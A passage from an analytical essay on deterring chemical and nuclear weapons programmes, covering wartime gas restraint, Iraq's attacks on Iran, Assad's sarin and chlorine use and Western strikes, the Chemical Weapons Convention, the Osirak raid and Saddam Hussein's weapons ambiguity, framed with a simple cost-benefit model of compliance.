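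Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why restraint lasted for gas but not for other weapons. Britain and Germany also feared each other's bombers, and both held back from bombing cities when the war began, but that restraint collapsed within a year. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributed the difference to military culture. The Royal Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing, so its officers planned for it and pressed for permission to do it. Most army officers in both countries regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed a mobile attack and contaminated ground they wanted to cross. They neglected training and equipment for it, so they had little to offer when a leader became interested.

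Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why people treated gas as a separate class of weapon when shells and fire kill just as horribly. He traced this to the declaration of 1899 and to the alarm about gas between the wars, which made its use a mark of barbarism and a step that only a head of government could approve. The Pacific war gives his argument some support. In 1945 the United States chose not to gas Japanese soldiers in the caves of Iwo Jima, even though Japan had few means of retaliating by then.

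The taboo explains British restraint less well, since British records show that Churchill was willing to break it. In June 1940, when a German landing seemed close, the head of the British army proposed using mustard gas on the beaches, and Churchill backed the idea. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff to study drenching German cities with gas. The planners advised against it, chiefly because they expected it to hamper the Allied armies in France and provoke German gas attacks on Britain.

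Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason armies in Europe did not use gas, but they also saw little use for it. Military culture and the taboo against gas kept B low in the compliance condition, so a moderate fear of retaliation was enough to deter them.

### Iraq's gas attacks on Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was soon on the defensive. Although it had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, it began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and tabun in 1984, in the first known use of a nerve agent in battle. Iran had almost no chemical weapons when the attacks began, so fear of retaliation in kind could not restrain Iraq.

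Only outside powers could have punished Iraq, and they did little. UN experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun in March 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq when condemning the attacks until 1986, and it never imposed sanctions over them. Most of the Council's members wanted to prevent an Iranian victory, and the United States was giving Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions. Western governments did restrict exports of the ingredients, which made the weapons harder to produce, but by then Iraq had its own factories. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. The US Senate voted for sanctions that autumn, but the bill never became law.

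By the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the Iraqi army regularly used nerve gas in its offensives. Its commanders had learned over five years that the chance of punishment was close to zero, so the size of the threatened penalty made almost no difference. Iraq did not use gas in 1991 against the American-led coalition, which was far better able to retaliate than Iran had been.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention added

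Iraq's attacks made negotiations on a stricter treaty more urgent, and the CWC came into force in 1997. Its members may not develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they may not attach reservations to the treaty. A member attacked with gas therefore has no right to use gas in return. Governments that had relied on their own gas for deterrence gave it up in exchange for inspections and whatever collective response the other members could organise.

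Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a quantity that suits that purpose. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Defining weapons by purpose closes the kind of loophole that Germany exploited at Ypres when it released gas from cylinders, but inspectors cannot learn an owner's purpose by counting tanks of chlorine.

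New members must declare their stocks and factories and destroy them under the supervision of OPCW inspectors, who also make routine visits to chemical plants. If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The accused government can protect unrelated secrets but cannot refuse entry, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect the accused to demand an inspection in return.

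The penalties are weaker than the inspections. The member states, meeting as the Conference of the States Parties, can suspend a violator's rights, such as its vote, and recommend collective measures. In grave cases they can refer the matter to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. This has been enough for governments that were willing to disarm. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023.

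The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop or possess biological weapons but, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, has no inspectorate. A member that suspects cheating can only complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the leak was not confirmed until President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Soviet leaders risked very little by cheating, because nobody could demand an inspection and they could veto any penalty in the Security Council.

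### Syria and the red line

Syria stayed out of the CWC and built up a large chemical arsenal, generally thought to be a counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons. After an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad turned into civil war, President Obama said on 20 August 2012 that his red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not say what he would do if Assad crossed it, and "a whole bunch" could be read as allowing smaller amounts.

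Assad's forces seem to have tested how far they could use chemical weapons without provoking a response. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that they had used sarin on a small scale several times in the past year. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, suggests that Assad may have taken the lack of any response as permission for a larger attack. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying less than half a ton of sarin in total hit the rebel-held Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at more than 1,400.

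Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but none of the options looked good. As the Century Foundation recounts, the Pentagon estimated that air strikes could destroy at most 25 to 30 per cent of the chemical arsenal. A light attack would let Assad boast that he had survived, while a heavy one might bring down his government and leave hundreds of tons of chemical agents for anyone to take. The British parliament voted against taking part, and in one poll 60 per cent of Americans opposed a strike while 9 per cent supported it. On 31 August Obama said he would ask Congress for approval, which he was unlikely to get.

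A reporter then asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but obviously wouldn't. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, telephoned soon afterwards to say it was a good idea. Obama and Putin had already discussed something similar. Russia and the United States agreed on terms on 14 September, and Syria joined the CWC. Its government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Although the civil war was still going on, an international operation had removed and destroyed all the declared weapons chemicals by August 2014.

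The threat was unusually successful as compellence, given how weak it looked from Washington, though it may have looked stronger in Damascus. Brookings' *Can a one-off military strike deter Syria’s Assad from using chemical weapons*, published in April 2018, points out that Assad and his Russian and Iranian backers did not know for nearly two weeks how devastating the attack might be, at a time when the rebels could still have overthrown him. Even a modest chance of being overthrown can outweigh the value of keeping chemical weapons, which are of limited use in a civil war.

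Assad also got a valuable assurance. The OPCW needed his government's help to find and move the weapons, so the United States had to stop pressing for his overthrow while the work went on. This assurance lowered q, the harm Assad could expect even if he complied, but the Syrian opposition saw it as a betrayal.

Critics of the deal, including Obama's former defence secretary Leon Panetta, thought that failing to carry out the threat had damaged American credibility everywhere. Its defenders replied that it removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have destroyed. Both can be right. The weapons that left Syria in 2014 were gone regardless of American credibility, but whether Assad kept his promise never to use gas again still depended on what he expected to happen if he broke it.

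### The switch to chlorine

In Resolution 2118, adopted unanimously on 27 September 2013, the UN Security Council decided in advance that any use of chemical weapons in Syria would lead to measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. But the Council would still have to vote on the specific measures, and Russia could veto them.

In April 2014 people in Kafr Zita, a rebel-held town in northern Syria, reported that a military helicopter had dropped poison gas. The gas was chlorine, packed into the improvised "barrel bombs" that the air force was already using. Syria had not included chlorine in its declared arsenal, and the country needed it to purify water. Chlorine was also much less deadly. The Century Foundation cites a count from an opposition-friendly source of about 130 chlorine attacks over two years that killed around seventy people, a small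 fraction of the number killed in one night at Ghouta.

International investigators were slow to name the attackers. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014, which confirmed that someone was using chlorine "systematically and repeatedly" but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint panel with the OPCW to identify the attackers. By late 2016 the panel had blamed the government for three chlorine attacks and the group calling itself Islamic State for one mustard gas attack. Britain and France then proposed sanctions, including an embargo on selling helicopters to Syria. Russia and China vetoed them in February 2017, and Russia later vetoed the panel's renewal. The vetoes blocked Council action even though the governments that wanted it had the evidence that Resolution 2118 seemed to require.

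The Century Foundation found the chlorine attacks puzzling. It wrote in early 2017 that either Assad had approved them, in which case they looked like "an irrational exercise in authoritarian machismo" with no strategic purpose, or he had lost control of his own forces.

Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, reached a very different conclusion in *Nowhere to Hide*. They argue that the attacks were part of a wider strategy of punishing civilians until rebel-held towns gave up. A resident of Kafr Zita said the gas came each time the rebels advanced nearby. Chlorine sinks into the basements where people shelter from ordinary bombs, so it can cause panic even when it kills few people. Chlorine attacks were also less likely than sarin attacks to make headlines abroad.

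This seems the better explanation, and it makes the government look highly responsive to the threat of punishment. Suppose that a sarin attack is worth 100 to Assad and a chlorine attack 40, and that he would lose 200 from an American strike. He puts the chance of a strike at 0.6 after sarin and 0.1 after chlorine. The expected penalty is then 120 for sarin, which is more than the attack is worth to him, and 20 for chlorine, which is less, so he gives up sarin and keeps using chlorine. To stop the chlorine attacks, his enemies would have to raise his estimate of the chance of a strike above 0.2, which means being ready to bomb Syria over attacks that often kill nobody.

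### Counting the attacks

GPPi has compiled the fullest public record of these attacks. By May 2020 it had collected 519 reports and classed 349 as confirmed. In its 2019 study, GPPi counted 336 confirmed attacks and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government and the rest to Islamic State. Around 90 per cent of the 336 came after the red-line crisis of August 2013, and at least 89 per cent involved chlorine.

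Lütkefend and Schneider (2020, *Methodology*) could not visit the sites, so they worked from online videos and reports by UN and OPCW investigators, doctors, rescue workers, human rights groups and journalists. They ranked these sources by reliability and gave each incident a score from 0 to 3. A score of 1 requires only one primary source, such as a medical charity that treated the victims, or two secondary ones. A score of 3 requires a finding by an official international investigation or several strong sources that agree. They counted every incident scoring 1 or more as confirmed, so their total includes some with fairly weak evidence.

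To decide who was responsible, they grouped the attacks, mainly by type of munition. In each group they looked for a few well-documented cases in which investigators had identified the perpetrator, then attributed the rest of the group to the same perpetrator. This is reasonable for chlorine bombs dropped from helicopters, since the rebels had no helicopters, but less secure for munitions fired from the ground.

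The count could be too high or too low. Few reports came out of territory held by Islamic State, where the researchers suspect that the government used gas repeatedly. Some reports may also describe conventional bombing, since chlorine is not the only cause of breathing trouble. Neither problem is likely to overturn the finding that most attacks came after the 2013 deal, although better reporting after Ghouta exaggerates the difference.

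### Did the air strikes restore deterrence?

On 4 April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun and killed up to a hundred people. The attack showed that Assad had kept or remade some of the sarin he had promised to give up. He may have thought the risk was low, since American officials had said days earlier that removing him was no longer a priority. Three days after the attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which the planes had reportedly flown, as the Washington Institute's *Military Strikes on Syria* describes.

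On 7 April 2018, chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France responded a week later with 105 missiles, according to RANE's *Assessing the Impact of the U.S. Led Strike on Syria* (2018).

In their 2019 study, Schneider and Lütkefend credit the United States and its allies with "reestablishing deterrence" through these strikes on both occasions, because there had been no sarin attack since 2017 and no chlorine attack since 2018.

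That claim has not held up well. The strike of 2017 may have deterred sarin, but chlorine attacks resumed, and rescue workers counted 19 of them during the government's campaign in Eastern Ghouta in early 2018. The study also came out only ten months after the second strike. In a later web essay, Schneider and Lütkefend (2020), in *The Syrian Regime’s Approach to Chemical Warfare*, record another chlorine attack in May 2019, on rebel positions near the village of Kbanah. The United States confirmed it four months later and did not respond with force. (The essay's introduction dates the two rounds of air strikes to 2018 and 2019. Its own timeline has the correct years, 2017 and 2018.)

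Brookings was more sceptical in an article published between the Douma attack and the second strike. Using figures from the Violations Documentation Center, which tracks civilian casualties in Syria, it found that reported chemical attacks fell only temporarily after the first strike. Brookings concluded that Assad would not have attacked Douma unless he thought he could withstand another strike. It also noted that he never repeated an attack on the scale of Ghouta, even though Obama had not used force. On this evidence, a large but uncertain threat deterred Assad more than a small strike he had already survived.

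In *Chemical weapons in Syria* (July 2018), de Bruijne and van der Meer of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, made the most careful attempt to test the question. They combined several lists of incidents and found seven periods in which attacks stopped or nearly stopped. Three of these followed Obama's threat in 2013 and the strikes of 2017 and 2018. They considered whether Assad had achieved his aims each time, or whether Russia and Iran had restrained him, and found neither explanation convincing. Russia and Iran had not stopped the attacks in the months before each crisis, so if they stepped in afterwards, the American threat was probably the reason. De Bruijne and van der Meer concluded, with "considerable caution", that force had brought temporary lulls.

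Their own figures give another reason for caution. After the first strike, of 59 missiles, about two and a half months passed without a reported attack. Attacks were rare for longer after two announcements. There was one incident in the five months after the OPCW announced in autumn 2014 that Syria's declared weapons were gone, and there were two in the nearly eight months after a similar announcement in January 2016. Either the announcements influenced Assad, perhaps because new attacks would have embarrassed Russia, or the lulls had little to do with outsiders.

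The lull after the second strike lasted longest, about thirteen months in GPPi's data. Three countries carried out that strike, which was heavier than the first, and they threatened to repeat it. But Assad also had less use for gas by then. Douma surrendered the day after the chlorine attack, and GPPi's interviews suggest that fear of more gas contributed to the surrender. He recaptured the south that summer, and in September 2018 Russia and Turkey agreed on a truce around Idlib, the main area still in rebel hands. This fall in B would have reduced the attacks even if he had not feared retaliation.

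Douma also shows that late punishment may matter little. The missiles arrived a week after the attack and six days after the surrender. According to the Lowy Institute's *Syria strikes mission accomplished*, the Pentagon conceded that Assad could probably still use chemical agents. After the strikes, he held the town and still had most of his air force and, apparently, a supply of chlorine.

Schneider and Lütkefend wanted the allies to destroy the helicopters that dropped the barrel bombs, but nobody tried this. It would have physically prevented attacks as well as punishing them, and threatened something Assad needed for the rest of the war. An analysis in Small Wars Journal predicts instead that a strike heavy enough to weaken the Syrian army would probably lead to more chemical attacks. Which is right depends on why commanders used gas. Destroying helicopters would reduce gas attacks if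 gas was just another weapon to drop from them, but if commanders used it because they were short of soldiers, weakening them further would give them more reason to use it. GPPi's evidence on munitions and units favours the first explanation for chlorine.

Threats and strikes probably made Assad more careful, but only for a few months at a time, and they discouraged sarin more than chlorine. FDD's *Assad Chemical Attack Shows Failure of U.S. Deterrence* (2018) blames inconsistent American responses, noting that several chlorine attacks early in 2018 had gone unanswered. From each of these, Assad would have learned that the probability of punishment was still low for the weapon he used most.

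### After Assad

The CWC's members did not penalize Syria under the treaty until April 2021, when they suspended its voting rights in the OPCW. They had never done this to a member before. The loss was trivial for a government that had survived ten years of war.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons, and the new government let the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 chemical weapons sites. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Several delegates complained that Israeli air strikes on Syria were hindering the inspectors.

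In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its teams had found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. Syria's OPCW envoy put the number at more than 70 and said the teams had also found ingredients for sarin. In June the government corrected Assad's declaration, adding a production plant and two storage sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, a step AP (2026) describes as a reward for cooperation. In August Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first such destruction on its territory since 2014. The bombs were empty, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* explains, and 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration were still open.

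By October the Syrian government had handed over more than 100,000 documents and was holding 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial before a special court, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

These finds only slightly change the assessment of the 2013 deal. It removed most of the arsenal, and Assad never again killed people with gas on the scale of Ghouta. But he kept enough to start again. Inspectors had suspected this for years, but they could not prove how much he was hiding while he controlled the sites and the records. They learned more from eighteen months of cooperation with the government that replaced his than from a decade of pressing Assad.

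### Russia

Syria was a small country with powerful enemies, and it still used gas hundreds of times. Russia now faces similar accusations. In November 2026, the British government called Russia "the gravest threat to the Convention" in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It accused Russian operatives of using Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in a 2018 attack in England that led to the death of a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. It also said that a similar agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and that a different toxin had very probably killed him in 2024.

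The accusations about the war in Ukraine mostly concern riot control agents such as tear gas, which the CWC allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. An army can use tear gas to drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, and soldiers under attack cannot easily tell it from a more dangerous chemical. Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that such attacks had affected almost 3,000 soldiers, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. The OPCW has found a toxic substance in samples from the front, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*, but it has not formally identified who used it. Britain and Ukraine want it to do so.

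Russia's representative told the same conference that the accusations were a baseless smear campaign and that Ukraine was the one using banned chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. TASS is a Russian state agency, and most of the evidence against Russia comes from Ukraine or governments that support it, so there is good reason to want an independent finding.

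It is harder to see what would follow from one. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. The members could go further and suspend Russia's vote, as they did Syria's. If they referred the case to the Security Council, Russia could veto any action there. Its nuclear weapons also rule out military strikes like those on Syria.

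Individual governments can and do impose sanctions without the Council. The European Union has frozen the assets of people and companies that it links to chemical weapons, in Russia and elsewhere, but its list had only 25 people and six companies in 2025. Western governments had already imposed far heavier sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and they would keep those in place even if Russia stopped using gas. Since p and q are almost equal for these heavier sanctions, the sanctions do almost nothing to enforce the ban on gas.

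## Iraq from 1981 to 2003: a bombed reactor and a leader called irrational

A government that does not expect the Security Council to act may bomb a suspected weapons plant on its own. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was a party to the NPT and admitted IAEA inspectors, who had not accused it of any violation.

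Israel first tried milder measures. It asked France and the United States to stop the project, but neither did. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, describes how Israel bombed the reactor core in a French port in the spring of 1979, damaging but not destroying it.

Iraq had given Israel grounds for suspicion. It had first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for at least five bombs a year, but France sold it a less suitable type. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that the purchase, whatever its declared purpose, was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

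After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without it "another Holocaust would have happened", and that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces Israel's "Begin doctrine" to this decision.

According to History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, an Israeli intelligence dossier described Saddam as a power-hungry, calculating risk-taker. Israeli officials did not think he was mad, and he might well have feared Israel's own nuclear weapons, but Begin did not want to stake the country's survival on that.

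### The law of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state. It has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". That right lasts until the Council has done what is necessary to restore peace.

Iraq had not attacked Israel in 1981, so Israel had to claim a right to act before an attack. Lawyers who accept such a right usually trace it to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in British-ruled Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River, killed an American and set fire to the ship. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment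 for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate to the need. Britain accepted this standard and claimed to have met it.

Some lawyers think Article 51 replaced the *Caroline* standard because it mentions only an attack that occurs. Others stress the word "inherent" and conclude that the older right survived. On this second view, pre-emptive force can be lawful because an imminent attack leaves no time to try anything else, but preventive force is much harder to defend.

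Osirak was not yet running when Israel bombed it, so the raid looks preventive. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could cause a meltdown. This argument treats the last safe opportunity to destroy a reactor as if it were the moment before an attack. A government could use the same argument to justify bombing almost any new reactor in an enemy country.

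The Security Council rejected Israel's claim on 19 June 1981. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a ["clear violation"](UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*) of the Charter.

The British delegate used Webster's language to say that Israel had faced no instant or overwhelming necessity. The American delegate, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected more narrowly that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which did not rule out a strike after diplomacy had failed.

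According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, the Council also called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions. The United States withheld some F-16s but released them within months. The law against preventive force therefore has the same weakness as the weapons bans, because it depends on other governments to punish violations. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not generally stop states from attacking nuclear programmes. But such fear has mattered at least once, when an Indian plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s lapsed partly because officials expected the world to condemn them.

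### What the strike achieved

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. Even a very advanced bomb needs about 5 kg. Reiter collected estimates of the reactor's annual output of 1 kg (the CIA), 2 kg (the Iraqis), 4 kg (France) and 8 kg (Israel).

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France would have noticed the extra demand for fuel and could have cut off the supply. Reiter concludes that inspectors and technicians would probably have prevented Iraq from getting a bomb this way.

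After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without "something to deter them with". Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the NPT so that the Iraqis could learn to deceive the inspectors. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Its scientists worked on enriching uranium at secret sites, which Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse.

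Researchers disagree about whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source is the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, whom several people familiar with the programme have accused of lying or exaggerating. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She describes the earlier work as "directionless and disorganized". Arms Control Wonk (2005) says that Iraqi scientists were unanimous that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme, but this claim overlooks Hamza's account.

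Those who argue that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb start from the fact that Iraq had none when it fought the United States in 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, argued that the delay was just long enough to ensure this. Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote the fullest defence of this view, pointed out that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult. France also refused to rebuild Osirak.

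Reiter answers that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates. He adds that Iraqi scientists had still not solved basic problems of bomb design by 1991. They would have faced these problems whichever material they used, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb by then even if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion lies between the two. The raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also gave Saddam a reason to pursue it with much more money and determination. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. It did not finish because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

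This seems the best reading, although nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the reactor had started up. He might have begun a secret programme anyway once inspectors got in his way. But in the compliance condition, the raid did raise his estimate of q, because Israel had bombed a plant that was open to inspectors, and of B, because a bomb now looked more useful for preventing the next attack.

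### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most were wartime attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr. These often failed because the attackers missed or did not know where the important plants were. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly.

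That finding rests on only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012, both by Israel, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*. Both targets were unusually easy to attack because each had concentrated its work in one place. We can infer little from these results about a government that has spread its plants across the country and buried some of them.

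Israel's other peacetime raid came in September 2007, when its aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected that attacking a sovereign country without warning or public justification would cause a "severe blowback". No such blowback followed, and Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that few leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate, and Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018.

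Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, whereas Iraq expanded its programme after Osirak. This is probably in part because Syria depended heavily on North Korea and had few scientists of its own. Israel's silence also made it easier for Assad to do nothing, since he could deny losing anything worth avenging. And Syria had hidden the reactor from the IAEA, so the raid gave it no reason to conclude that governments that admit inspectors will be bombed anyway. The civil war that began in 2011 makes the raid's longer-term effect impossible to judge.

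In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A government with only a little equipment may decide that starting again is too expensive. One that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster and has more officials with a stake in doing so, and the attack may convince any doubters among its leaders that they need a bomb.

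Early strikes therefore have the best chance of working but are the hardest to justify legally. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox. An attacker that waits until the threat is imminent has a better legal case, but by then may no longer be able to destroy the programme.

Iraq also shows how much more inspectors can achieve with full access. American bombing in 1991 left some nuclear sites untouched because the United States did not know about them. After the war, UN inspectors found the secret programme and dismantled it. But they could do so only because Iraq had lost a war and faced sanctions until it disarmed.

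### Kuwait, 1990 to 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, it was deeply in debt from its war with Iran, and Saddam accused Kuwait of keeping oil prices low by producing too much. A week earlier, he had told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. She told him at the same meeting that the United States took no position on border disputes between Arab states. The United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait and had made no clear threat to fight for it.

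Nobody had tried to deter Saddam from invading Kuwait, so the invasion shows little about whether a threat would have worked. His behaviour afterwards is harder to explain. The Security Council gave him until 15 January 1991 to withdraw, and the United States and its allies sent more than half a million troops, but he did not withdraw.

In *Deterrence and Compellence in the Gulf* (1992), the political scientist Janice Gross Stein argued that Saddam believed the United States meant to destroy his government whatever he did. If he was right, withdrawal would have humiliated him without making him safer. He also seems to have expected heavy casualties to make the Americans stop. Both beliefs made the threat less effective, the first by raising q and the second by lowering the penalty he expected.

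### Chemical weapons in 1991

Iraq still had large stocks of chemical weapons, which it had used freely against Iran. It fired about forty missiles at Israel and a similar number at Saudi Arabia and its neighbours, but all of them carried conventional warheads, and it did not use gas against coalition troops.

On 9 January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and showed him a letter from President George H. W. Bush. In it, Bush warned that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or supported terrorism against the coalition. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond to a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Bush had privately decided against using them, but the threat's effect depended on what Saddam believed.

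Several Iraqis later said that deterrence had worked. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors that Iraq had feared nuclear retaliation. Aziz and a former head of military intelligence gave similar accounts. All were speaking to foreigners, and some wanted foreign help, so they had reasons to say what their listeners might like to hear.

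The letter's other warnings had less effect. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and Iraqi agents attempted a few attacks abroad. Perhaps Saddam thought a nuclear response to burning oil wells was too unlikely to worry about. Or perhaps he had reasons not to use gas that had less to do with the letter than it seemed.

Iraq did not use chemical weapons in 1991, partly for practical reasons. Coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, coalition aircraft had disrupted Iraqi supply lines, and the ground war lasted only a hundred hours. Saddam gave another reason when the FBI interviewed him in captivity in 2004. He said that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran because its sovereignty was at stake, which was not the case in 1991.

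A recording from January 1991, which American forces captured in 2003, fits this explanation fairly well. In it, Saddam asks for assurance that the chemical and biological weapons are ready for use, but says he would use them only in case of great necessity. He seems to have been keeping them to deter an advance on Baghdad. If so, he and Bush were each trying to deter the other, and neither did what the other most wanted to prevent. But Bush may never have intended to go to Baghdad, and Saddam's weapons may have had no influence on him.

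The evidence does not show how much weight Saddam gave to the threat of nuclear retaliation, the risk of losing power, or the limited military value of gas. But under any of these explanations, he had the weapons and held back because he expected to lose more than he would gain by using them.

### The weapons Iraq no longer had

After the war the Security Council required Iraq to declare and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes before it would lift sanctions. Iraq declared some of its stocks and secretly destroyed most of the rest in the summer of 1991, without keeping proper records. It did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. By then inspectors had caught Iraq in so many lies that they had little reason to believe its claim that nothing was left.

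The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles. It reported that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had hoped to restart some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Saddam told the FBI that he had kept inspectors out mainly because he worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was than about what the United States might do to him. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured records for the US military, report that he was also worried about Israel. According to one of his closest associates, he told a meeting of senior officials that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because that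 might encourage Israel to attack.

Saddam needed to look as if he might still have the weapons to deter Iran, but he had to prove to the United States that he did not. He also doubted that proof would help. American officials had said that sanctions should stay while he was in power, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy. Saddam reportedly described the choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. On that view p equalled q, so he had no reason to comply.

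Braut-Hegghammer doubts that the ambiguity was a deliberate strategy. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraqi officials could not agree on how much to reveal about past cheating, because each admission confirmed that they had lied before. She also argues that Saddam did not fully control what his subordinates hid. The journalist Steve Coll adds in *The Achilles Trap* (2024) that Saddam thought the CIA already knew he had no weapons, so he saw the American accusations as a pretext.

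These accounts fit the last months before the war better than the idea that Saddam was bluffing. In November 2002, with American troops gathering in the region, he let the inspectors back in, and in December Iraq declared, truthfully, that it had no banned weapons. A leader determined to keep everyone guessing would not have done that. But fear of Iran may still help explain why he had cooperated so little with inspectors in earlier years.

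### The dispute over deterring Saddam

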